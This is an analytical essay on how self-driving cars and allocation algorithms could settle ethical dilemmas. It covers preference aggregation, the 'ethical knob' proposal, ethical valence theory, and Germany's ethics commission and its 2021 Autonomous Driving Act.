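All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. The researchers averaged their suggestions and gave 46% of the vote to the nonprofit's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were only three employees, each employee's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

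The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers. The half of the recipients that received least got about 20% of the donations under the algorithm, compared with 5% under the dispatchers. The algorithm sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% rather than 18.3%, and reduced the median distance from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are simulated, and the researchers planned to deploy the system in the field next. Their design leaves the final decision to a dispatcher, who sees the top twelve recommendations and how each group ranked them.

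Participants said that helping to design the algorithm made it seem fairer to them. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food.

### Three choices before anyone votes

Both systems are presented as legitimate because they combine people's views. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this justification is weaker than it looks, because society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They cannot leave these decisions to the vote, because it cannot start until they are made. Baum compares this to women gaining the right to vote, which required a vote by men.

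In the car system, only people who visited a website have standing. Baum's example is a car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants, who gain from a quicker journey while everyone else bears the pollution and has no say. The food project was more careful about whom it included, but it still left out the people with the greatest need.

Baum illustrates measurement with an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while a car that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. The designers of either car could say they had measured her real view. Similarly, an employee of 412 Food Rescue favoured short trips when she answered the paired questions, but poor areas when she wrote her own rule.

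Baum's example for aggregation is Condorcet's paradox. If three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats all the others. The car's summary model cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each option a single score. But this requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and that comparison needs its own justification. The model also handles absolute convictions badly, because someone who thinks that a car must never swerve into a bystander cannot put a finite weight on doing it.

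In a follow-up paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could manipulate all three choices to bias the result. Baum concludes that voting at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. This is still worth something if the alternative is a weighting a carmaker chooses in private, but the designers should defend the three choices to the public as well as the votes.

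### Whether a prediction can stand in for a vote

Predicting people's votes gives them no chance to read about the question, change their minds or abstain, as they could in a real vote, and the algorithm counts ballots they never cast. Visitors who answered the Moral Machine survey did not appoint a proxy to decide for them who should die. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) adds that people may not be aware of their preferences before someone asks, in which case there may be no settled preference to predict.

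Predicted votes can also distort the overall result. Online platforms for public consultation increasingly use models to fill in votes that participants did not cast. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, warn that these inferred votes can make proposals appear to have more or less support than they really do, or change how they rank.

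Defenders reply that people cannot vote on everything. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argues for "voting avatars", software agents that act as voters' proxies, because direct democracy would demand informed opinions on too many issues. There is also no time to hold a vote when a car is about to crash. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) reports that adding predictions from language models trained on citizens' choices between policy proposals to a sample of voters gave a better estimate of the population's preferences than the sample alone. This supports using predictions to estimate opinion, but it does not give them the authority to decide.

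A better reply is that people often let others vote for them, provided they have agreed to it. Participants in the food project came close to giving this kind of consent, since they inspected their models and chose between them. One participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case reactions. If the researchers had chosen the model by accuracy alone, they would have given him a proxy he did not want.

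### The danger to minorities

Averaging can leave a minority with less influence than its numbers would suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups, each made up of people who think alike. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so that a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. By their formula, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputes as the angle widens. A minority of 25% gets its way in about 20% of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but in only about 9% when the angle is 150 degrees.

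The result is worse if people report their weights strategically. The majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average match its true preferences, and whenever the game has a stable outcome (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute. Lee and colleagues think this is very unlikely in their system, because nobody can foresee which decisions their model will affect. That is plausible for food donations, but in a binding poll on whether cars should favour passengers or pedestrians, people could easily see which way to exaggerate.

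Other ways of combining the models have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group case the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which follows one person drawn by lot, gives the minority exactly its share in expectation but ignores everyone else's views. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a less drastic method that keeps the voter models separate and uses voting rules that aim to give groups their fair share over a series of decisions. Its tests included models of countries learned from the Moral Machine. Taking turns suits food donations, since a pantry that loses today can win next week, but it suits collisions less well because later decisions don't help a pedestrian who has already been hit.

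None of these rules removes a prejudice that most voters share. In some parts of Europe, for example, the majority is hostile to Roma people, according to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

### Filtering intuitions through reflection

One response is to count people's intuitions only if they pass some test. The idea comes from John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises judgements about cases and general principles in light of each other until the two fit together. Lee and colleagues built a version of this into their sessions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then answered new comparisons to retrain the model.

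In 2021 the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a collective version of reflective equilibrium, with the Moral Machine as their test case. Survey results are one input to a deliberation that seeks coherence between public attitudes and competing ethical principles, so some preferences shape policy and others are excluded. The preference for saving more lives has much better support than the preference for saving executives over homeless people, which is an obvious candidate for exclusion because few ethical theories support it and most of Bigman and Gray's participants rejected it when they could choose equal treatment.

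Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that people should not have children. Somebody also has to decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, which are prone to groupthink, and when they should stop. These are again questions of standing and measurement, and whoever answers them takes back some of the power the vote was meant to spread. But they can at least publish a reason for every preference they exclude, which other people can dispute, whereas an average provides no reasons.

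Noothigattu and colleagues allow for such a filter. They want to add legal and ethical principles over time and use the vote only for choices the principles don't settle. A regulator that wanted cars to ignore gender could start by requiring equal weight for men and women.

### What would need verifying

The last step is the easiest to verify. For each option, the car multiplies each of 23 features by its weight and adds the results, then takes the option with the highest total. Engineers could test or even prove that the software does this correctly, assuming the sensors supply the right features.

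It is much harder to show that the weights represent the voters. That would require checking each voter model against answers not used in its training, as Lee and colleagues did, and reporting the worst results as well as the average. A model that is right 56% of the time is barely better than a coin toss. The paper on the car system reports no such check for the Moral Machine voters.

Even if the model of each voter is good, small errors in the same direction can change the result of a vote. Lequeu and colleagues therefore test whether predicted votes preserve the pattern of opinion across a group, using four consultations with more than 90,000 participants. A similar test for a self-driving car would be to put new dilemmas to a sample of the original voters, hold a real vote and compare the winner with the system's choice.

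Those dilemmas would need to include the injuries and uncertain outcomes that the survey left out. The current system could not handle them because, as Noothigattu and colleagues concede, its 23 features cannot represent probabilities or degrees of harm.

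## The proposal to let owners set their car's ethics

A simulated vote produces one answer for everybody, including people who would have voted against it. The ethical knob would instead let the people in each car choose for themselves. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control that the passenger, who in a private car is usually the owner, sets before any emergency arises. It has three positions. When the car must kill either its passenger or someone else, it behaves as follows:

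| Setting | One pedestrian or the passenger | Several pedestrians or the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Kills the passenger | Kills the passenger |
| Impartial | Follows a default or chooses at random | Kills the passenger |
| Egoist | Kills the pedestrian | Kills the pedestrians |

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous range of settings. The setting gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by the probability that the person dies, and it performs the manoeuvre with the lower result.

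At x = 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, driving on scores 0.28, so the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve. With several people on one side, the car multiplies that side's score by their number.

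The car protects its passenger whenever the passenger's risk of death is more than (1 − x)/x times the pedestrian's. That ratio is two-thirds at x = 0.6, but only about 1% at x = 0.99. At the higher setting, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death.

### Who would be liable

The case for the knob is largely legal. A human driver who did nothing to cause the danger can often plead necessity, a defence for people who harm others to escape a serious danger they cannot otherwise avoid. The harm must be proportionate to the danger. Contissa and colleagues think this defence could cover even a driver who kills several pedestrians to save his own life.

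A programmer has a weaker claim to the defence of necessity because he is in no danger himself. Some legal systems may not let him use it for programming a car to kill one person to save another, and Contissa and colleagues think none would excuse him for programming it to kill several people rather than one. With the knob, someone whose own life is at stake makes the decision, so the defence may apply again.

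If a passenger chose the egoist setting and her car killed a pedestrian to save her, necessity could protect her from criminal punishment. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge her more. The altruist setting leaves her with much less to answer for, since it puts her own life at risk. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, her life is not at stake, so the setting is irrelevant and the car should minimise deaths. A human driver in that position could stay on course, because the law condemns killing more than letting die, but a passenger who picked the rule in advance cannot rely on that distinction.

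But the same point about timing could undermine the necessity defence, because the passenger sets the knob at home, when she is in no more danger than the programmer at his desk. Contissa and colleagues reply that her life is at stake in the crash and that she foresaw this when she chose, but they doubt that necessity could excuse a certain killing to avoid a 2% risk. They leave each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be. A manufacturer whose knob allowed a more selfish setting would be liable along with the passenger. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, warns that a setting that shields the company from liability may leave users solely responsible.

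### The tunnel problem

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar had already made a moral case for letting the person in the car decide. In his tunnel problem, you are alone in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out and trips just in front of a narrow tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

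Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no right answer that a designer could apply to every case. For the person in the car, it is effectively an end-of-life decision, and medicine leaves those to patients, who decide whether to have chemotherapy or accept resuscitation. A doctor who overrode them would be paternalistic, and Millar calls it paternalism by design when an engineer settles the problem for every buyer. An elderly passenger might always prefer to die rather than kill a child, and a car programmed to save her instead would override a serious moral commitment. Millar does not want cars to ask about everything, but thinks the case for asking is stronger when the choice is graver, as in medicine.

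Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports a poll of just over 110 readers, mostly men, on the same problem. Of these, 64% said the car should hit the child. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. The sample is too small and self-selected to show much about public opinion, but even among readers of a robotics site, few wanted the people who build the cars to decide.

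The philosopher Roger Crisp replied to Millar in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*. Millar would not let an owner choose a program that swerves only to avoid males, so he already accepts that some answers are wrong. Crisp thinks it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer we don't know. We might then let people choose within a reasonable range because of our ignorance, not because they have a right to choose. Crisp adds that few people would call it wrong for a driver to give up her life for the child's, while many would call it wrong to kill the child. A driver who wants the lowest chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and Crisp applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. One reader objected that people admire the sacrifice because it is voluntary and would not approve of forcing it on anyone.

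Another reader's comment on Crisp's post contains the best objection to the medical analogy. A patient who refuses chemotherapy decides only about herself, but the passenger in the tunnel problem also decides about the child. A closer comparison would be two patients who need the same donor organ, with the doctors letting one of them decide who gets it.

This objection defeats only half of the proposal. A passenger who moves the knob from impartial towards altruist accepts extra risk so that other people face less, which is much like refusing treatment, but moving it towards egoist imposes risk on people who have not agreed to it. Even the altruist settings need a limit, because the person who sets the knob may be travelling with children, who would share the extra risk.

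### What people approve of and what they would buy

The damage the egoist half would do depends on how many people would use it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), which Science in the Classroom reprints with notes in *Driving on autopilot*.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of lives saved, and only 23% approved when it would save a single pedestrian. Most people therefore do not think a car should kill its passenger in the tunnel problem.

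The next two surveys asked about buying a car. In the third, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protects its passengers, but 19 for one that minimises casualties when this meant sacrificing the participant and a family member. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. An algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for the participant's own car.

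Participants did not want a law requiring the sacrifice, although one could remove the temptation to leave it to others. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at a median of 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

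Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive. If it delays the adoption of safer cars, the delay could cause more deaths than the regulation prevents in rare dilemmas. The worry is reasonable, but the gap between 59 and 21 is weak evidence of how large the delay would be. Participants in 2015 rated a car they could not yet buy, just after reading about a crash in which it kills them. Real buyers would also consider price, convenience and the overall chance of a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that attitudes at the start of a new public issue may not last.

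### The case for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone would be better off if the law required all cars to minimise harm, even people who would choose a selfish setting if they could. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, presents the argument through a road user called Johanna. Some invented figures for her annual risk of death per 100,000 show its structure:

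| | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 2 | 4 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1 | 3 |

Johanna is safer if she protects herself, whatever everyone else does. Her risk is 1 rather than 2 if the others minimise harm, and 3 rather than 4 if they protect themselves. The same is true for every other road user, so they all choose the selfish setting and face a risk of 3, when they could all have faced 2 by minimising harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. A mandatory setting solves it, but good intentions do not, because nobody can be sure that other people have set their cars to minimise harm.

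The argument works only if the figure of 3 is higher than the 2, and Pan gives an example with three people in two cars. Suppose two people share a car, the third travels alone, and a crash will kill everyone in one car or the other. Under a mandatory setting, only the person travelling alone dies. If both cars are selfish and each is equally likely to control the outcome, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three has a 50% chance of dying under selfish settings and a 33% chance under the mandatory one.

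The result depends on each person being equally likely to be any of the three. In this example, someone who always drives alone dies every time under the mandatory rule, but only half the time under selfish settings. A rule that is best for the average person can therefore be worse for a lone commuter, who has a self-interested reason to reject it. Pedestrians have the opposite interest, because selfish settings put them at risk and they have no knob of their own.

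The argument also depends on cases in which selfishness causes extra deaths. In the tunnel problem one person dies either way, so an egoist car only moves the death from the passenger to the child. The collective loss comes from crashes where the options differ in how many people would die or how likely they are to die, such as a choice between certain death for a pedestrian and a 2% risk to the passenger.

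The argument also assumes that people care mainly about their own safety. The surveys of car buyers support this, although 36% of the Robohub readers wanted the car to kill them instead of the child. Finally, the argument assumes that the mandatory setting won't put people off driverless cars altogether. If it does, the figure of 2 is too low, because more people will die in crashes that human drivers cause.

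Finally, the table leaves out any penalty for selfishness, such as higher premiums, fines or moral discomfort. In lecture slides also called *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor describe a preliminary simulation of 1,000 cars whose settings change with experience over 1,000 rounds. The population soon converged on egoism when these penalties were low, but converged on altruism when they were high. A high enough premium might therefore have the same effect as a mandate, but it would also let rich owners buy the right to endanger other people.

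### Ethical valence theory

The knob weighs passengers against everyone else but treats all third parties alike. Ethical valence theory also ranks the people outside the car. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the idea that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed. The claim is stronger the more severe the injury would be. They measure harm as

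h = c · |v_after − v_before|

Here the difference is the change in the person's velocity in the collision, and c is a constant that is larger for more vulnerable people. The car then averages the harm over each manoeuvre's possible outcomes.

Each person also has a valence, which represents how acceptable the public finds it to favour them. In Evans and colleagues' example, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers. They based this order partly on the Moral Machine results, so it is open to the same doubts about whether people really want cars to consider age. They acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission forbids such distinctions and suggest ranking road users by vulnerability instead.

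A moral profile turns the claims and valences into an action. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk counts as severe when the change in velocity exceeds a limit based on crash data, such as 6.9 metres per second for pedestrians and 7.8 for people in a frontal crash.

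Evans and colleagues simulated a car that must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall:

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruist car does not protect the pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian would put him at severe risk too, so the egoist car does not protect its passengers. At the lower speed, both risks fall below the limits, so the altruist car protects the pedestrian and the egoist car protects its passengers.

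An owner who picked "altruism" from a menu would probably be horrified to learn that her car would run over a child at an ordinary urban speed. Her consent means little if she cannot predict what the car will do. A regulator would have to test each profile across many speeds and collisions and tell buyers what it found. The simulation also assumed that the car knew everyone's position perfectly, but a real car does not.

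In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues replaced the two profiles with three decision rules. One minimises the largest expected harm to any person while keeping the harm to others below a danger threshold, another minimises total harm, and the third penalises unequal distributions of harm. All three can take valences into account. They deny that the car makes moral decisions and place responsibility on the people who design, build and deploy it. They also concede that programming such rules is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society.

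### Owners, makers and the public

An owner can consent only for herself, which supports letting her choose a more altruistic setting than the law requires. Consent is weaker in a driverless taxi, where the owner is a company, and absent if the car chooses its own setting. In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to choose the setting in simulated collisions, aiming to balance passengers' preferences against social values.

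Manufacturers have technical expertise, but they also have a commercial interest in how a car's ethics are set. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards cars that favour passengers, because passengers buy or rent the cars.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. This would avoid an explicit ranking of lives, but a car without a setting still brakes or swerves according to some rule. Unless the law specifies that rule, the manufacturer chooses it.

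A public rule is the only one of these options that gives pedestrians a say. The surveys show that such a rule may be unpopular, but they covered only rules requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers. They did not cover a law that limits how far settings can favour passengers and leaves owners free to favour them less.

Rawls's idea that coercion should be justified by reasons everyone could accept helps to decide what the limit should be. A pedestrian has no reason to accept a greater risk of death because the owner paid for the car, but she could accept a rule because it lowers the risk for everyone, provided it lowers her own risk and not just the average road user's. Evans and colleagues draw on a similar test by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. They leave the car's designers to apply the test, so a pedestrian's acceptance is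 again only hypothetical.

The test rules out the egoist setting more clearly than it shows what should replace it. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm, also inspired by Rawls, that minimises the risk to whoever is worst off. Contissa and colleagues apply it to a car that can either drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's algorithm makes the car swerve, because the highest risk to any one person is then 60% instead of 90%. A car that minimises expected deaths drives on, because the expected number of deaths is then 0.9 instead of 1.8.

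Contissa and colleagues object that someone who did not know which of the four people they would be should prefer the second car, which gives them a 22.5% chance of dying instead of 45%. They find Leben's approach more plausible for injuries. If the car must paralyse either both of one person's legs or one leg of each of three people, there is an arguable case for spreading the harm. The pedestrian with a 90% risk could also object that a lower average risk does not help her. Road users could defend either rule to each other in good faith, so somebody still has to choose between them. One argument for leaving that choice to a legislature is that it answers to pedestrians as well as car buyers.

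## Germany's ethics commission and its law on autonomous driving

In 2021, Germany's parliament required driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first and does not weigh people by personal characteristics. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, call this the first comprehensive law on self-driving cars but say its treatment of dilemmas is still ambiguous. Much of the law's ethical content came from a commission of experts who had not fully agreed on when a car may hit one person to save several.

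### The commission

The federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the commission in July 2016. Luetge (2017), a member of the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few countries, if any, had asked a broad committee of independent experts for an ethics code before they regulated automated driving.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The others included two more law professors, a former federal prosecutor, a philosopher, a business ethicist, an auxiliary bishop, the chairman of the national federation of consumer organisations and the president of the ADAC, a motorists' club. Daimler's board member for legal affairs and Volkswagen's head of research and development were also members.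 No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

The full Commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin, and its members test-drove experimental cars. Five working groups prepared the topics, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf chaired the one on unavoidable harm. In January 2017 the members heard outside experts, among them the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin on dilemmas and a director of the car industry's association. The Commission published twenty rules that June. Many of them concern matters other than dilemmas, such as data, liability and handing control back to a human driver. Under Rule 5, cars should avoid dilemmas by driving defensively, so the rules about dilemmas apply only when this has failed.

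### The balance of risks and the priority of life

Under rule 2, a state may license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the Commission calls a positive balance of risks. The same rule gives the protection of individuals precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". These two requirements can conflict. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 70, so the balance is positive, but pedestrians are in more danger. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, similarly warns in *Enter Technico* that a fall in total accidents may just shift risk from the people in cars to more vulnerable road users.

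Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. As far as the technology allows, a car must accept damage to either if this prevents an injury to a person. The Commission recognised that a car that hits a road tanker to avoid a cyclist may cause an oil spill, and that damage to a power line could black out a region and injure people indirectly. It kept the rule anyway, because engineers can implement it now and it should reduce harm in most accidents.

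Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. Programmers cannot settle these in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", partly because of how German criminal law treats emergencies. Paulo and colleagues explain this with an ancient example, in which a shipwrecked sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them. Under German law the killing is unlawful, but the killer may be excused because it would be too much to demand that he give up his own life. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a harder case, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight wagon from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel thought the official was not culpable.

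A court makes such judgements afterwards, about one person under extreme pressure, and the Commission argued that they cannot readily be turned into general instructions beforehand. It also objected, much like Millar, that even a programmer who decides correctly for someone takes a life-or-death decision away from that person. These are good reasons to distrust any particular program, but someone still has to write one, and leaving out an ethics setting would not change that.

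### Rule 9 and the offsetting of victims

Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The first part is clear, although it conflicts with the Moral Machine respondents' preference for saving the young. The second and third are hard to reconcile. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches three people on a crossing, and it can avoid them only by mounting the pavement and hitting a man standing there. A program designed to reduce the number of injuries would steer onto the pavement, which looks like offsetting one victim against three.

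The Commission tried to distinguish between reducing risk before an accident and choosing whom to sacrifice during one. Before an accident, nobody knows who its victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population although a few people, not known in advance, will suffer serious side effects. But it refused to conclude that a car in an emergency may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong.

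The program that engineers write in advance is the same one that runs in the emergency. Permission to write code that steers the car onto the pavement is therefore useless if running that code is forbidden.

A further passage suggests how to reconcile the two halves of rule 9. When several people are already in imminent danger, the Commission thought it reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest. If the car is sliding on ice and all four people are in the road ahead, it should steer towards the one rather than the three. But the man on the pavement was safe until the car turned towards him, so the car should not steer at him. The Commission admitted that it had reached no consensus on this point and recommended further study.

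The distinction is also difficult to program, because a car with failed brakes endangers everyone it might reach, to different degrees. It might have a 90% chance of hitting the three people on the crossing and a 5% chance of hitting the man on the pavement. Rule 9 contains no threshold, so someone has to decide whether a 5% chance puts the man in the group already in danger.

The fourth part raises a similar problem for passengers. In the Commission's example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The Commission held that nobody may impose a duty on the person in the car to die for others. It also held that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If children playing in the road count as uninvolved, the car may neither drive over the cliff nor hit them.

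### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

The ban on offsetting comes from German constitutional law. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable, and the courts take this to mean that the state may never treat a person as a mere object. In the leading case, decided in February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane about to be used as a weapon, even with innocent passengers on board. The court held that when the state kills the passengers as a means of saving others, it denies them the value that every human being has for their own sake.

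Under the strict reading, this also applies to cars. A law requiring cars to drive into one person to save three would dispose of that person's life for the benefit of the others, and the number saved could not justify it, because dignity cannot be added up. The Commission acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute the court's position but thought lawmakers should follow it.

The opposing reading is that roads differ from hijackings in two ways. The first is the Commission's point that nobody knows the victims when the program is written. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, passed before anyone knew which passengers it would kill. Any citizen might have been on the plane or on the ground, so the rule could have lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack, yet the court rejected it. The second difference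 is that the people on the plane were almost certain to die, whereas a car usually chooses between probabilities. Turning away from a 30% risk to three people and towards a 10% risk to one is much less like an execution. This seems to me the better argument in ordinary traffic, but it weakens as the risk to the one person approaches certainty.

Vaccination is also an imperfect comparison. The vaccinated person gains protection from the disease, and no doctor chooses who will be harmed, while a swerving car heads for somebody it has detected. Rules for allocating donor organs are a closer comparison because they choose between identifiable people. Hospitals follow general rules, some patients die because others rank higher, and few people think this degrades those who die. But everyone on a waiting list is already in danger, so organ allocation supports saving the greater number on the icy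 road but does not support hitting the man on the pavement. He is more like the healthy visitor in Thomson's example, whom the surgeon may not cut up for his organs. Transplant doctors also consider a patient's physical condition, which rule 9 forbids a car to do.

The Commission's condition that risk must fall "in equal measure" needs interpretation too. Suppose a program cuts a passenger's annual risk of death from 4 to 2 per 100,000 and a pedestrian's from 3 to 2. Read literally, the condition rules out this program, although it makes both groups safer. A more sensible version would require only that the risk falls for every group of road users. Regulators could check this if manufacturers estimated the risk to each group separately.

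### What parliament enacted

The Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021 and added new sections to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e(2) no. 2, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) as amended in May 2026, requires a car that can obey the traffic rules by itself and has an accident-avoidance system. The system must meet three conditions:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
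- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

Parliament therefore adopted some of the Commission's positions and left out others:

| The Commission's position | Section 1e(2) no. 2 |
|---|---|
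| Human life comes before property and animals | Included |
| No distinction by personal features | Included |
| No offsetting of victims | Not mentioned |
| Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Only a general aim of reducing harm |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Not mentioned |

The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could therefore claim that its car satisfies the third condition whether the car always saves the larger group, never leaves its lane or chooses at random. The first condition favours the car that saves more people, but the constitution may forbid that choice if the strict reading of dignity is right, so manufacturers have to guess which view a court would take.

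The second condition is also less precise than it sounds. Suppose a car can either pass a cyclist with a one-in-a-million chance of killing her or scrape along a row of parked cars with no risk to anyone. If life has absolute priority, the car must scrape the parked cars. A car that followed this rule strictly could hardly drive at all, since every journey puts somebody's life at some small risk for the sake of convenience. The Act may instead mean that life has a very high weight, but it does not specify that weight. In terms of Goodall's formula, parliament ranked the severities without giving the numbers a planner needs.

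The 2022 ordinance that implements the Act, as the government adopted it, forbids cars to put the protection of their occupants above that of other road users and bystanders. The Act had left this point open, and a Mercedes representative had suggested that the company's cars would protect their occupants first. European Union rules from August 2022 contain the same ban and also direct manufacturers to consider how vulnerable each road user is. An ethical knob with an egoist setting would therefore be illegal, but neither text expressly forbids an owner to choose a more altruistic setting.

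The Act deals more clearly with a milder problem, Goodall's example of a car stuck behind a fallen branch. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a safe place and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stay safe. These rules don't help in a collision, because there is no time to consult the supervisor.

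In the remaining cases, Hölzer would have the car brake by default instead of swerving. United Nations rules for lane-keeping systems already restrict swerving in a similar way, allowing it only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with anyone else and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A braking default fits the dignity argument, because the car does not turn towards anyone who was safe, and engineers can test it more easily than a rule about weighing lives. But it is not neutral, because when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a car that only brakes leaves most of the risk with her and keeps its passenger safe.

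### How the authority checks

A manufacturer applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, for an operating permit. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's current text, the KBA must grant the permit if the car meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has made a binding declaration that it does. The manufacturer must also assess the car's risks, show the KBA how it did so, and prove that the car's critical parts are protected against the dangers it found. A separate authority approves the area where the car may drive. Lexmea's listing of the ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, includes further rules on applications, market surveillance and revocation.

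Since the Bundesministerium der Justiz's version of the law of November 2023, lawmakers have amended it to accept a European type approval in place of the German permit, but a car must still meet the requirements of section 1e(2).

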